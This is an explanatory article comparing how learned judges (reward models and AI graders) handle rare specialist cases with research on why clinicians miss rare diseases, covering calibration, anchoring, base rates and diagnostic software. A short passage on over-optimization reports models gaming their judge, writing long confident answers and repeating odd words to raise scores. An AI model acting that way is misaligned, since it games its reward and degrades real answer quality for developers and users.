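# How reward models and AI graders judge rare specialist cases, and what rare-disease misdiagnosis teaches about escalation

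## Learned judges, rare cases and the comparison with diagnosis

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by another AI system. Developers rely on learned judges because AI systems produce far more text than people can grade. The two main kinds are reward models and AI graders. A reward model learns from human comparisons of answers to give each answer a numerical score, which developers use to train another model. An AI grader, also called an LLM (large language model) judge, is a language model instructed to score answers, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

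Someone can check a learned judge's verdict only if they know the right one. Almost any doctor could do this for a question about influenza, but for a disease with forty known patients, perhaps only a handful of people in the world could, and the developer probably employs none of them. Doctors have faced a version of this problem for decades. They miss rare diseases, often for years, and researchers have studied why this happens and what helps. Only some of their findings apply to learned judges.

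### What a judge takes in and puts out

A reward model takes in a prompt and one answer, and puts out a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with people's preferences, describes the usual construction. Developers start from an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred, and adjust the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The formula behind the adjustment is

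P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The further answer a scores above answer b, the higher the predicted probability that a person would choose a. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

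The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding five points to every answer to a given prompt would leave each predicted preference unchanged, so training does not fix the overall level of the scores. A score of 4 on a question about a rare enzyme deficiency therefore need not mean the same as a 4 on a question about flu, and neither score measures confidence. A gap near zero can mean that two answers are equally good or that the model cannot tell which is better. On a rare case, the second explanation is plausible, and the gap alone cannot rule it out.

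An AI grader reads a set of instructions, the original question and one or more answers, then writes a verdict, often with an explanation. Lambert reprints an early and influential set of instructions from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The grader must compare two responses, give a brief explanation and finish by naming a winner or declaring a tie, without favouring an answer for its length or its place in the order. Other formats are common. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found graders that score a single answer against a rubric, check an answer against a reference text, or attach a safety label.

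Rubrics make grading more consistent, but they do not supply knowledge the grader lacks. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. A grader can check the criterion "exactly five distinct artifacts" by counting. Another criterion requires a description of each artifact's historical significance, and a fluent but invented description could satisfy a grader that lacks the facts. Someone who knows the field has to put those facts into the rubric, unless the grader already has them.

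Learned judges do three jobs. In training, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and an optimization algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models have long done this scoring, and graders with rubrics now do it too in subjects where no program can check the answer. In evaluation, developers use judges to compare finished systems. In monitoring, a judge keeps checking the output of a system in use. Healthcare researchers have adopted graders quickly. Li and colleagues found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and another 46 from the first two months of 2026. The most common grader in these studies was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so their agreement figures may understate what current graders can do.

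### Rare in the world and rare in the data

Rare diseases are the best-documented example of rare specialist cases. In the European Union, a disease counts as rare if it affects no more than 5 people in 10,000, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Under American law, the limit is 200,000 patients nationwide. One rare disease may affect only a handful of people in the EU and another as many as 245,000, according to the European Commission's *Rare diseases* page.

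Rare diseases are common when taken together. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) counted 6,172 of them in Orphanet, a European reference database, and estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of people worldwide, or 263 to 446 million, have one at any given time. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives a higher figure for the EU, about 8%. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues are sceptical of the older estimates of 6–8%, which they trace to American publications from around 1990 that offered no supporting analysis. Their own figure is deliberately cautious, since it leaves out rare cancers and covers only about two thirds of the diseases it could in principle include. The true share is probably between one person in 29 and one in 12.

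Most rare-disease patients have one of a small number of diseases. Of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million, while the 149 most common account for roughly four fifths of all patients. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* reports the same pattern, with 84% of the diseases accounting for less than 1% of the patients. If a judge were tested on a random sample of rare-disease patients, most would have one of the 149 most common diseases, so a good result would reveal little about how well it judges cases of the thousands of others.

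A case can be rare in the world or rare in a learned judge's training data, and the two usually go together. Shourick, Wack and Jannot (2021), in *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*, compared the prevalence of 3,128 conditions with the number of medical publications about each. Given one condition from a more common group and one from a rarer group, their best search method used publication counts to put the two in the right order about 95% of the time. Medical publications are only part of what a language model reads, but the rest of the internet is unlikely to reverse the pattern.

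How common something is in medicine does not always match how common it is in training text. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, affects few people but receives a great deal of public attention. *LUQ* (2024), a paper on measuring uncertainty in long answers, points out that language models may therefore know a lot about it. Conversely, a phrase that hospital doctors read every day can be nearly absent from training text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) counted 10,766 uses of AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable", meaning no fever and stable basic measurements) in a collection of hospital discharge notes. It estimated that about 12 documents used the abbreviation in that sense in Dolma, an open collection of training text several terabytes in size. By contrast, GBM, short for the brain cancer glioblastoma, had 1,824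 uses in the notes but appeared in roughly 204,000 Dolma documents.

It is not yet clear how much each kind of rarity contributes to errors. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested language models as diagnosticians and compared diseases that appear about equally often in text but differ in prevalence. Matching the diseases this way hardly reduced the models' disadvantage on the rarer ones, but there were too few matched pairs to rule out exposure to text as the explanation. The answer matters because a developer can collect more cases if they are plentiful in hospitals and scarce only in the data. If hardly any cases exist, more collecting will not help much, and experts will be scarce too.

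A case can also be common in one part of a judge's training data and absent from another. ALS may appear often in the text first used to train a reward model's underlying language model, but never in the human comparisons used to train it to score. Here, a rare case is one that only specialists can assess and whose kind seldom appears in the judge's training data or in the data developers use to set its confidence threshold. Many rare diseases fit this definition, though a famous one may not. An obscure point of maritime law could also fit.

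### Terms for confidence and for passing a case on

The base rate is how common a condition or kind of case is, before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. Suppose a skin sign appears in every patient with a one-in-a-million disease and in one of every thousand other people. In a city of a million, one person will have the disease and the sign, and about a thousand will have the sign without the disease. Someone with the sign therefore has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having the disease, even though everyone with the disease has the sign.

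A reference standard is the verdict that testers treat as correct when they test a judge. If an answer names a particular inherited disease, a genetic test of the patient may supply that verdict. Often the only reference standard is expert opinion, and then the choice of experts can change the result a great deal. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the same grader's agreement with experts was 0.83 when a match with any one expert counted, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

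Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a judge attaches 90% confidence to a hundred verdicts and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated; if sixty are right, it is overconfident. Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration on rare cases, because the rare cases are too few to move the average. Jiang and colleagues found that small language models, of a size that a hospital could run on its own machines, were badly overconfident about diseases at the rarest end of the scale. Those models were making diagnoses and not grading them, so the result is a warning about judges and no more than that. (Li and colleagues also use "calibration" for procedures that make scores fairer, such as swapping the order of two answers. That is a different thing.)

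The terms abstention, coverage and escalation describe what happens when a grader's confidence is low. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant answers 1,000 questions from doctors in a week and an AI grader checks the answers. On 100 of them, including one about an unusual metabolic disorder, the grader's confidence falls below a threshold and it abstains, meaning it returns no verdict. Its coverage, the share of cases that receive a verdict, is 90%. The hospital can then escalate the metabolic question by sending it to a specialist in metabolic medicine or to a stronger judge.

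When a judge abstains, the case is not necessarily escalated. A developer preparing training data may throw the uncertain examples away, which takes little effort but removes the cases the judge most needs to learn from. Accuracy also means little without coverage, the share of cases a judge answers, because a judge can look excellent by answering only the easy questions. A judge that abstains on most of its work is of little use.

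### How far a judge resembles a clinician

A doctor with a puzzling patient and a learned judge with a puzzling answer both have to weigh how well an explanation fits against how common it is, with little or no experience of the right answer. Both also have to decide whether to settle the case or escalate it. These similarities make the medical evidence useful, but the two situations also differ in ways that affect which lessons apply to learned judges.

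The most basic difference from diagnosis is that a judge assesses an answer rather than a patient. *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases* (Benito-Lozano, Arias-Merino and colleagues, 2022) divides the route to a diagnosis into the time before the first medical visit, the time until referral and the time from referral to diagnosis. Doctors can ask another question or order another test at many points in this process. A typical judge sees a piece of text at the end of some such process, and has no patient to examine if the question leaves out the decisive symptom. But it does have a proposed answer, and recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one. A judge can also reward good prose over correct medicine, an error with no exact counterpart in diagnosis.

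Learned judges are also very cheap to run. According to Lambert, one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. A developer can run the same case twenty times, reverse the order of the answers or reword the instructions, and see whether the verdict changes. A doctor can't repeat a diagnosis this way, because they would remember the earlier visits. Remedies for misdiagnosis that failed in medicine because they took too much of a doctor's time may therefore be worth reconsidering for AI judges.

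Running a judge many times repeats its errors too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. Averaging twenty runs of one model removes noise but not the bias they share, so twenty matching verdicts from that model are much weaker evidence than twenty from independent doctors. Patients with rare diseases usually see a variety of doctors. Willmen, Willmen and colleagues (2023), in *Rare diseases*, studied 78 patients at a German specialist clinic, who had seen six physicians or hospitals on average before they reached the expert. This is miserable for the patient, but each new doctor is another chance to catch the mistake. A single judge grading a million answers offers no such chance. Adding a second judge may help less than expected, since Li and colleagues warn that models from the same family tend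 to share gaps in their knowledge.

Training adds a problem that doctors do not face, because it changes a model's answers to suit the judge, while a disease's symptoms do not adapt to a doctor's habits. Lambert writes that in this kind of over-optimization, the judge's scores usually keep rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Models have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and even to repeat odd words that happened to raise the score. If a judge is weak on rare cases, training can turn an occasional mistake into a frequent one, and few people are able to notice mistakes in those cases.

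Finally, a judge seldom gets feedback on how a case turned out. A reward model is trained on fixed records of what people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. A later genetic result reaches the judge only if someone collects the outcomes and uses them to train or test it. Doctors can miss outcomes too. Willmen and colleagues note that when patients change physicians, the earlier physician's reasoning tends to get lost. That physician may well never hear the final diagnosis. Record-keeping can partly solve the problem for a judge, because a developer can store every verdict and compare it with the outcome years later, provided that someone keeps the link between the two.

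## Why clinicians misdiagnose rare diseases

A doctor can miss a rare disease by reasoning badly about the patient, or by not knowing the disease well enough to recognise it. The care system can also fail to bring the decisive information or the right specialist to the case. Many misdiagnoses have more than one of these causes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### One hundred diagnostic errors

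Much of the later argument starts from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), a study of 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who specialise in adult medicine. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. The researchers read the records and interviewed the doctors when they could. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

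Cognitive factors, meaning faults in how a doctor gathered or interpreted information, contributed to 74 of the 100 cases. System factors, such as poor communication and inefficient procedures, contributed to 65. Seven cases were nobody's fault. The other 93 each had at least one kind of factor, so 46 must have had both. The researchers listed 548 separate factors, an average of nearly six for each of those 93 cases.

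In the study by Graber and colleagues, the most common single cause of diagnostic error was premature closure, in which the doctor reached a diagnosis and stopped considering reasonable alternatives. Missing knowledge was uncommon. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, put its share in that study at about 3%. But the few knowledge gaps that Graber and colleagues found mostly involved rare conditions.

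That last detail matters more for rare diseases than the 3% does. Even if a study of general internal medicine finds that doctors nearly always know enough, it can tell us little about how they handle diseases they have never seen. *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* points out that no doctor can know all of the thousands of rare diseases. A family doctor seldom sees any one of them.

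### Base-rate neglect and betting on the common disease

Base-rate neglect, strictly speaking, leads doctors to diagnose rare diseases too often, so it doesn't explain why they miss them. Mandell (2024), in *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, gives the example of a healthy 20-year-old with sudden, severe pain in the chest and back. The symptoms fit aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, but that is so rare at 20 that a doctor should first consider more likely causes, such as a collapsed lung.

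Doctors who miss rare diseases often rely too heavily on the base rate. They assume the common explanation, which is usually right, and stop looking for others. A calculation shows why this is both reasonable and dangerous.

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a certain sign appears in 90% of patients and 1% of everyone else. In a population of a million, 100 people have the disease and 90 of them show the sign. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 people without the disease. The probability that someone with the sign has the disease is therefore

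90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A doctor who rules out the rare disease at this point will be right more than 99 times in 100. Now suppose the doctor checks for a second sign, just as strong as the first and independent of it. (Independent means that, among patients, having one sign makes the other no more likely, and the same holds among everyone else.) Of the 90 patients, 81 have the second sign too. Of the 9,999 others, about 100 do. The probability is now

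81 / (81 + 100) ≈ 45%

A third sign of the same kind would raise the probability of disease to nearly 99%. These figures come from Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to follow in odds. Each sign is 90 times as common in patients as in other people, so each one multiplies the odds of disease by 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 111 after the first sign, and reach 0.81 to 1 after the second.

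The serious mistake is to stop after the first sign, because a doctor who always does so misses all 90 of the patients who show it. The doctor is still right about 111 other people for every patient missed, and so has little reason to suspect a problem. Diagnosing the disease in everyone with the first sign would be no better, because 9,999 of those diagnoses would be false. Checking for the second sign leaves 181 people to investigate, 81 of whom have the disease.

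Real signs are seldom independent, so the second one is less useful than this. A common illness may well produce both signs. If 20% of the 9,999 people without the disease also had the second sign, finding it would raise the probability only to about 4%. The doctor needs a sign that the common illness does not usually produce, which researchers call a discriminating feature.

Doctors also give weight to features that are typical of a disease but don't help distinguish it from the alternatives. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, randomly assigned 55 residents (doctors in specialist training) to different versions of four written cases. The odds that a resident would diagnose the disease were 2.83 times as high in versions with extra features of this kind. When a rare disease resembles a common one, the same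 habit could make the common diagnosis seem more likely with every shared symptom.

### Twenty-six years with nosebleeds

Hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia (HHT), an inherited disorder of the blood vessels, affects between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 people, which makes it about as rare as the disease in the calculation. It usually begins with nosebleeds, but many healthy children also have them, so a nosebleed alone is very weak evidence of HHT. Doctors can make a definite diagnosis without a genetic test if the patient has at least three of four features: nosebleeds, small widened blood vessels on the skin or in the mouth and nose, malformed vessels in internal organs, and an affected relative.

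For *A long diagnostic delay in patients with Hereditary Haemorrhagic Telangiectasia*, Pierucci, Lenato and colleagues (2012) interviewed 233 patients of a specialist centre in Italy. On average, symptoms began at age 14 and patients were diagnosed at 40. Only 88 got the right diagnosis at their first consultation. The most common misdiagnosis, in 66 cases, was "fragility of capillary vessels", which explains a nosebleed but gives clinicians no reason to ask about family history. Twenty-two patients had severe complications before they were correctly diagnosed.

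More than half of this delay came before patients first saw a doctor about their symptoms, at age 29 on average, so doctors' reasoning cannot explain that part. Patients with the least schooling waited 36 years for a diagnosis, compared with 21 years for those with the most.

The doctor's prior knowledge made a large difference. Among patients who were the first in their family to be diagnosed, a quarter got the correct diagnosis at the first consultation. Most of them had gone to an ear, nose and throat doctor, a sensible choice for a nosebleed. Among patients with an already diagnosed relative, about half got the correct diagnosis, and specialist HHT centres made 41 of those 60 diagnoses. A known family history and a specialist's knowledge both add information that an ordinary first consultation may lack. These figures come from telephone interviews about events that were sometimes decades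 old, and they leave out everyone who never got a diagnosis.

The care system can also give doctors misleading information. Mandell warns that electronic records can copy a tentative diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks established. A consultant who accepts it without reviewing the evidence repeats the first doctor's premature closure. Classifying this mistake as either a reasoning error or a system failure would be somewhat arbitrary, since it requires both.

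### Experiments on anchoring

Anchoring means adjusting a first impression too little when later evidence goes against it. Mandell describes a man with stomach pain and a history of pancreatitis caused by alcohol. He says he has not drunk for years, and his pancreatic enzymes are normal. A doctor anchored on pancreatitis decides that he is lying or that the laboratory made a mistake, and misses the ulcer that is causing the pain.

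A large study led by Dan Ly found evidence that something like this happens with real patients. It covered 108,000 people with heart failure who came to American veterans' emergency departments short of breath between 2011 and 2018, according to UCLA Health. Staff recorded a reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient. RT Magazine's *Bias May Affect Testing for Pulmonary Embolism* reports that doctors were a third less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, if that reason mentioned heart failure. Yet embolisms were equally common over the next 30 days whether or not heart failure was mentioned, which suggests that some diagnoses came late.

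The study could not show that the wording caused the difference. JournalFeed's *Anchoring* notes that staff probably had reasons for mentioning heart failure in some cases but not others. The groups also differed in how many patients had previously been hospitalized for worsening heart failure (25.5% versus 43.6%), so some doctors may have been responding to the patient's history rather than the wording.

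An experiment can rule that out by controlling what each doctor reads. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) first tested what 68 Dutch residents knew. The residents then diagnosed written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail near the beginning. They took longer over the misleading cases and were less confident about them, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Residents who knew more spent about as long on these cases as those who knew less, and felt about as sure. Knowledge of the features that distinguish one diagnosis from another was the main predictor of who resisted the misleading detail.

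### Experiments on availability

Availability bias means overrating a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, often after a recent case. It could plausibly lead clinicians to miss rare diseases, since they have nearly always seen the common lookalike more recently. The experimental evidence is mixed.

*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) tested 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.19 on the rest, as availability bias would predict. First-year residents did better on the lookalikes, scoring 2.03 compared with 1.42 on the rest. Both groups improved on the lookalikes when they went back and analysed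 the findings systematically.

A larger study using the same method, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), did not find the bias among 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States. Seeing a similar case beforehand did not significantly increase the number of residents who gave the earlier case's diagnosis. The residents also reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones, in 115 seconds compared with 129. This does not fit well with the idea that haste causes most errors, although people also tend to be quicker on cases they find easy.

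Differences in knowledge may explain why the bias appears only sometimes. In their 2020 study of 62 residents, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues used a similar set-up and then tested the residents' knowledge. Residents saw the name of a disease, followed by 24 findings one at a time, and had up to two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. Those who scored well on the discriminating features made an average of 0.35 availability errors on the four lookalike cases, while the others made 0.97. The two groups had similar clinical experience, and both took about 79 seconds on each of these cases, so the higher scorers do not seem to have made fewer errors by thinking harder.

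That study measured knowledge residents already had, so some other difference between them could explain the result. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, addressed this by randomly assigning 91 Brazilian residents to a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, identified the findings that distinguished between diagnoses, and compared their lists with those of experts. A week later, the researchers showed them a case meant to induce bias and then tested them on similar-looking cases.

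Residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the lookalikes, against 0.24 for those who had studied the other group. When no misleading case came first, the exercise made no significant difference (0.36 against 0.41). If it had simply improved their diagnosis of these diseases, it should have helped in both conditions. It seems to have helped mainly by making residents less likely to be misled by the earlier case, and even then they got most of the lookalikes wrong.

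All of these studies used written cases, and most participants were still in training. The diseases were not especially rare; one of the lookalikes in the 62-resident study was coeliac disease. A doctor can study the features that distinguish a few causes of jaundice in an afternoon, but not those of several thousand rare diseases.

### Confidence and accuracy

Doctors could make up for gaps in their knowledge if they knew when to ask for help. For that, their confidence has to fall when their accuracy does, but it hardly seems to fall on hard cases. *Bold and Wrong*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians easier and harder cases. The physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and only 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They asked for more reference materials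 on the harder cases, but the more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) tested feedback as a remedy in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. The 116 Dutch medical interns who finished the experiment diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. Some got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also got an explanation of the correct diagnosis. They all then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without help. Both kinds of feedback raised accuracy, from 49% without feedback to 65% and 68%.

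The researchers also measured how closely interns' confidence tracked their accuracy, using R², which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.05 for interns who got no feedback, 0.12 for those who learned whether they were right, and 0.19 for those who also got an explanation. On the difficult X-rays, it stayed between 0.01 and 0.02 regardless of feedback. Interns' average confidence on these was 54%, but they got 40% right. On the easy ones, confidence and accuracy nearly matched, at 63% and 65%.

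The finding on difficult cases calls for caution because the test included only two. Each intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them, so a real relationship between confidence and accuracy would have been hard to detect. The measure also compares confidence and accuracy across interns, so it doesn't show whether a given intern feels less sure when wrong.

In the earlier study of 117 residents, Staal, Alsma and colleagues found almost no relationship between a resident's average confidence and average accuracy (R² = 0.03). But the same residents were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. A doctor's doubt can therefore give some indication of which of their own cases to recheck, even if it is useless for choosing between doctors.

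*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviewed 77 studies and found that clinicians' confidence was not well calibrated, whatever their experience. Some studies reported overconfidence and others underconfidence. In a few, experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence to match. Whether they can do the same for a disease they have never heard of is much less clear, since the case may look ordinary to them.

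### The dispute between bias and knowledge

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry is the best-known advocate of the view that cognitive biases cause most diagnostic errors. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* applies this view to 30 emergency department cases and finds 168 instances of 25 biases, five or six in a typical case. Anchoring was the most frequent, in 16 cases. It tended to come early in the sequence of errors, while confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports a diagnosis already chosen, came later. "Zebra retreat", in which a doctor considers a rare diagnosis and then backs away from it, appeared in only two cases, but that count excludes any case in which the doctor never thought of the rare disease.

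Geoff Norman and colleagues argued in a 2017 review that the evidence for cognitive bias as a cause of diagnostic error was much weaker than the idea's popularity suggested. Of 213 studies of cognitive bias in health care, they judged that only 15 examined its role in such errors. Courses that taught doctors to recognise biases had not reduced errors where this had been tested. Norman and colleagues concluded that missing knowledge was a significant cause, while accepting that bias probably contributes too. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues later argued again in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that knowledge plays a central role. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply to the 2017 review, defends teaching about bias. It also concedes that clinical reasoning is hard for either side to study, because it is fast and rarely documented, and even the clinician may not be aware of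 its steps.

Reconstructing those steps afterwards is very unreliable. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases from a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and an incorrect one in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome looked right and 3.45 when it looked wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from a medical society devoted to improving diagnosis, so they were not novices.

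This weakens any count of biases taken from known errors, including the 30 emergency cases and, to a lesser degree, the hundred errors from 2005. Reviewers of a known error can see that the doctor stopped too early, but they may not be able to tell whether the doctor knew of a reason to go on. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* makes this criticism of the 2005 study. It had more detailed information about how students reasoned, and it attributed errors to faulty knowledge or skills far more often. It suggests that the 2005 study may have classed hidden knowledge gaps as premature closure. But students know less than experienced doctors, so the comparison can't show how often that happened.

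*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* provides evidence against the idea that knowledge gaps are the main cause of misdiagnosis in rare diseases. Physicians worked through five cases of hormonal disease, and 52 of their 111 diagnoses were wrong. Lack of knowledge was the cause no more often in the rare diseases than in the more common ones. Of the eight wrong answers for phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour, five were atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, and the main error was premature closure. However, the study was small and a medical textbook would cover all five conditions, so the result may not hold for a disease with forty known patients.

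The most convincing view is that the two causes work together. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues illustrate this with one of the hundred errors from the 2005 study. A patient had a steadily raised white blood cell count because of a bone marrow disorder, but the doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The 2005 researchers classed this as a reasoning flaw because the doctor overestimated the significance of the blood count. But a doctor who knows of the marrow disorder might not know that it can look like this, and so would not think of it. That missing detail may explain the doctor's premature closure. For rare diseases, such gaps in knowledge are probably far more common than the 3% figure implies.

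### What each view predicts for a learned judge

Suppose a patient has lifelong nosebleeds, and the notes mention red spots on the lips and a father who also has nosebleeds. An AI system attributes the nosebleeds to fragile capillaries, and an AI grader approves the answer. If bias is the main problem, the grader has enough information about hereditary hemorrhagic telangiectasia (HHT) but failed to use it, and would list all four features of the disease if prompted separately. Changing the procedure should then help, for instance by having the grader write down its own alternative diagnoses before it sees the proposed answer.

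If missing knowledge is the main problem, the grader should be unable to list the features reliably. More time to reason would mostly produce a longer justification for the same verdict, whereas a good reference text on HHT should change the verdict. Errors should also become more frequent as diseases become rarer in the training data. The experiments with residents suggest an intermediate possibility, in which the grader can describe HHT but does not connect spots on the lips with it. A general quiz about the disease would not reveal that gap, so the questions have to cover the features that distinguish HHT from similar diseases.

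A reward model only returns a score, so a developer cannot question it in this way, but can change one discriminating detail in the case, such as the father's nosebleeds, and check whether the scores of the competing answers change. If they do not, the model either has not learned what the detail means or gives it no weight. Favoring the common disease is a particular risk for a model trained on cases like those in the calculation. The common answer would win 111 times for every time it lost, so training would put little pressure on the model to learn the exception.

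If the family history is missing from the text an AI judge reads, neither more knowledge nor a better procedure will help. This is equivalent to a system failure in clinical diagnosis, and the remedy is to collect the missing information or withhold the verdict.

Developers can separate these explanations more cleanly than medical researchers can, because they can give the same judge the missing facts and change nothing else. But they are as prone to hindsight bias as the 37 physicians were. Someone who already knows that a grader's verdict was wrong will probably find anchoring in its explanation. It is safer to give reviewers a mix of right and wrong verdicts and have them label the reasoning before they learn which is which.

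## How diagnostic software performs on rare diseases

Giving diagnostic software the facts it needs eliminates some of its errors but not others. This is relevant to learned judges because AI graders run on the same kind of language model that now makes many of these diagnoses. In tests published in 2026, leading systems diagnosed between 20% and 83% of cases correctly. Much of that spread comes from how researchers built the tests.

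### Programs that match symptoms to a catalogue

The older tools for rare diseases rely on a catalogue of each disease's features. Most use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of abnormalities that runs from broad terms to narrow ones. A clinician picks the terms that describe the patient, and the program ranks diseases by how well their features match those terms.

Phenomizer, one of the first such tools, gives more weight to features that fewer diseases share. The weight is −log p, where p is the share of catalogued diseases that have the feature. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Orphanet database connects some features with a single disease and others with more than a thousand. In a catalogue of 4,000 diseases, with logarithms to base 2, a feature found in one disease would have a weight of about 12, and a feature found in a thousand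 would have a weight of 2. Phenomizer also gives partial credit for near matches. Nosebleeds and bleeding gums are different terms, but both come under abnormal bleeding, so matching one with the other gets the lower weight of that broader term.

A score like this measures fit and ignores how common each disease is, which is base-rate neglect in the strict sense. This neglect does little harm if the clinician already has good reason to suspect a rare disease. LIRICAL, a later tool, uses odds instead. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) explains that LIRICAL estimates how strongly each feature counts for or against each disease, then gives every candidate a probability. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier calculation with one sign and then two.

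Exomiser adds genetic evidence from the patient's DNA sequence. It filters out variants that are common in the population or look harmless, then ranks the genes containing the remaining variants. A gene scores well if its known effects, in people or laboratory animals, resemble the patient's features. Because it uses animal data, Exomiser can suggest a gene that nobody has yet linked to a human disease.

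All of these programs can miss a disease that is missing from the catalogue or only thinly described in it. They can also miss one if nobody enters its decisive feature, either because the vocabulary has no good term for it or because the clinician did not think it mattered. This problem is more likely with symptom checkers, which question patients directly. A patient with HHT, the inherited blood-vessel disorder, would report the nosebleeds but might not mention the red spots on the lips unless asked. Designers of a checker for the general public also have good reason to rank common illnesses first.

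Several recent papers compare language models with Exomiser, including the 2026 paper just mentioned and *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), which introduced a rare-disease model called RareSeek-R1. Both ran Exomiser on the patient's features alone, without DNA. This is fair in that every system gets the same information, but Exomiser's designers built it to combine features with DNA. Winning such a comparison therefore doesn't show that a language model would beat Exomiser in a genetics clinic that has sequenced the patient.

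### Language models and agents that search

A language model can read a doctor's notes as written, so no symptom is lost because a menu has no entry for it. The main danger is that the model will rank the possible diagnoses wrongly. *Assessing the Utility of Large Language Models for Phenotype-Driven Gene Prioritization* (2024) suggested that general models lean towards common cases and do less well on rare ones. Those models are now old, but the problem has persisted. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, cite a meta-analysis in which language models working alone ranked the correct rare disease first in only 35.4% of cases.

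Models can also stop considering alternatives too soon. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues found that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's findings). M3 Global Research, a market research company, reports that models tend to settle on one diagnosis prematurely when several are possible, which looks a lot like premature closure in doctors.

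Agents are language models that can use tools, such as a literature search, over many steps. One of the best known in this field is DeepRare, which can also look up similar patients in a database of 67,795 solved cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that, on 370 cases originally collected to test LIRICAL, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 39.5% without the database and in 51.6% to 56.0% with it. A patient who resembles nobody in the database will presumably benefit less from it.

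Nguyen and colleagues built their own system, liteOdyssey, by writing down how experts reason about rare diseases and having a language model follow that procedure. To improve the procedure, they ran the model on 50 practice cases, and a second model criticised its reasoning. Clinicians accepted a proposed change only if it was medically sound and did not worsen results on other cases. Seventeen of the 42 rounds led to changes.

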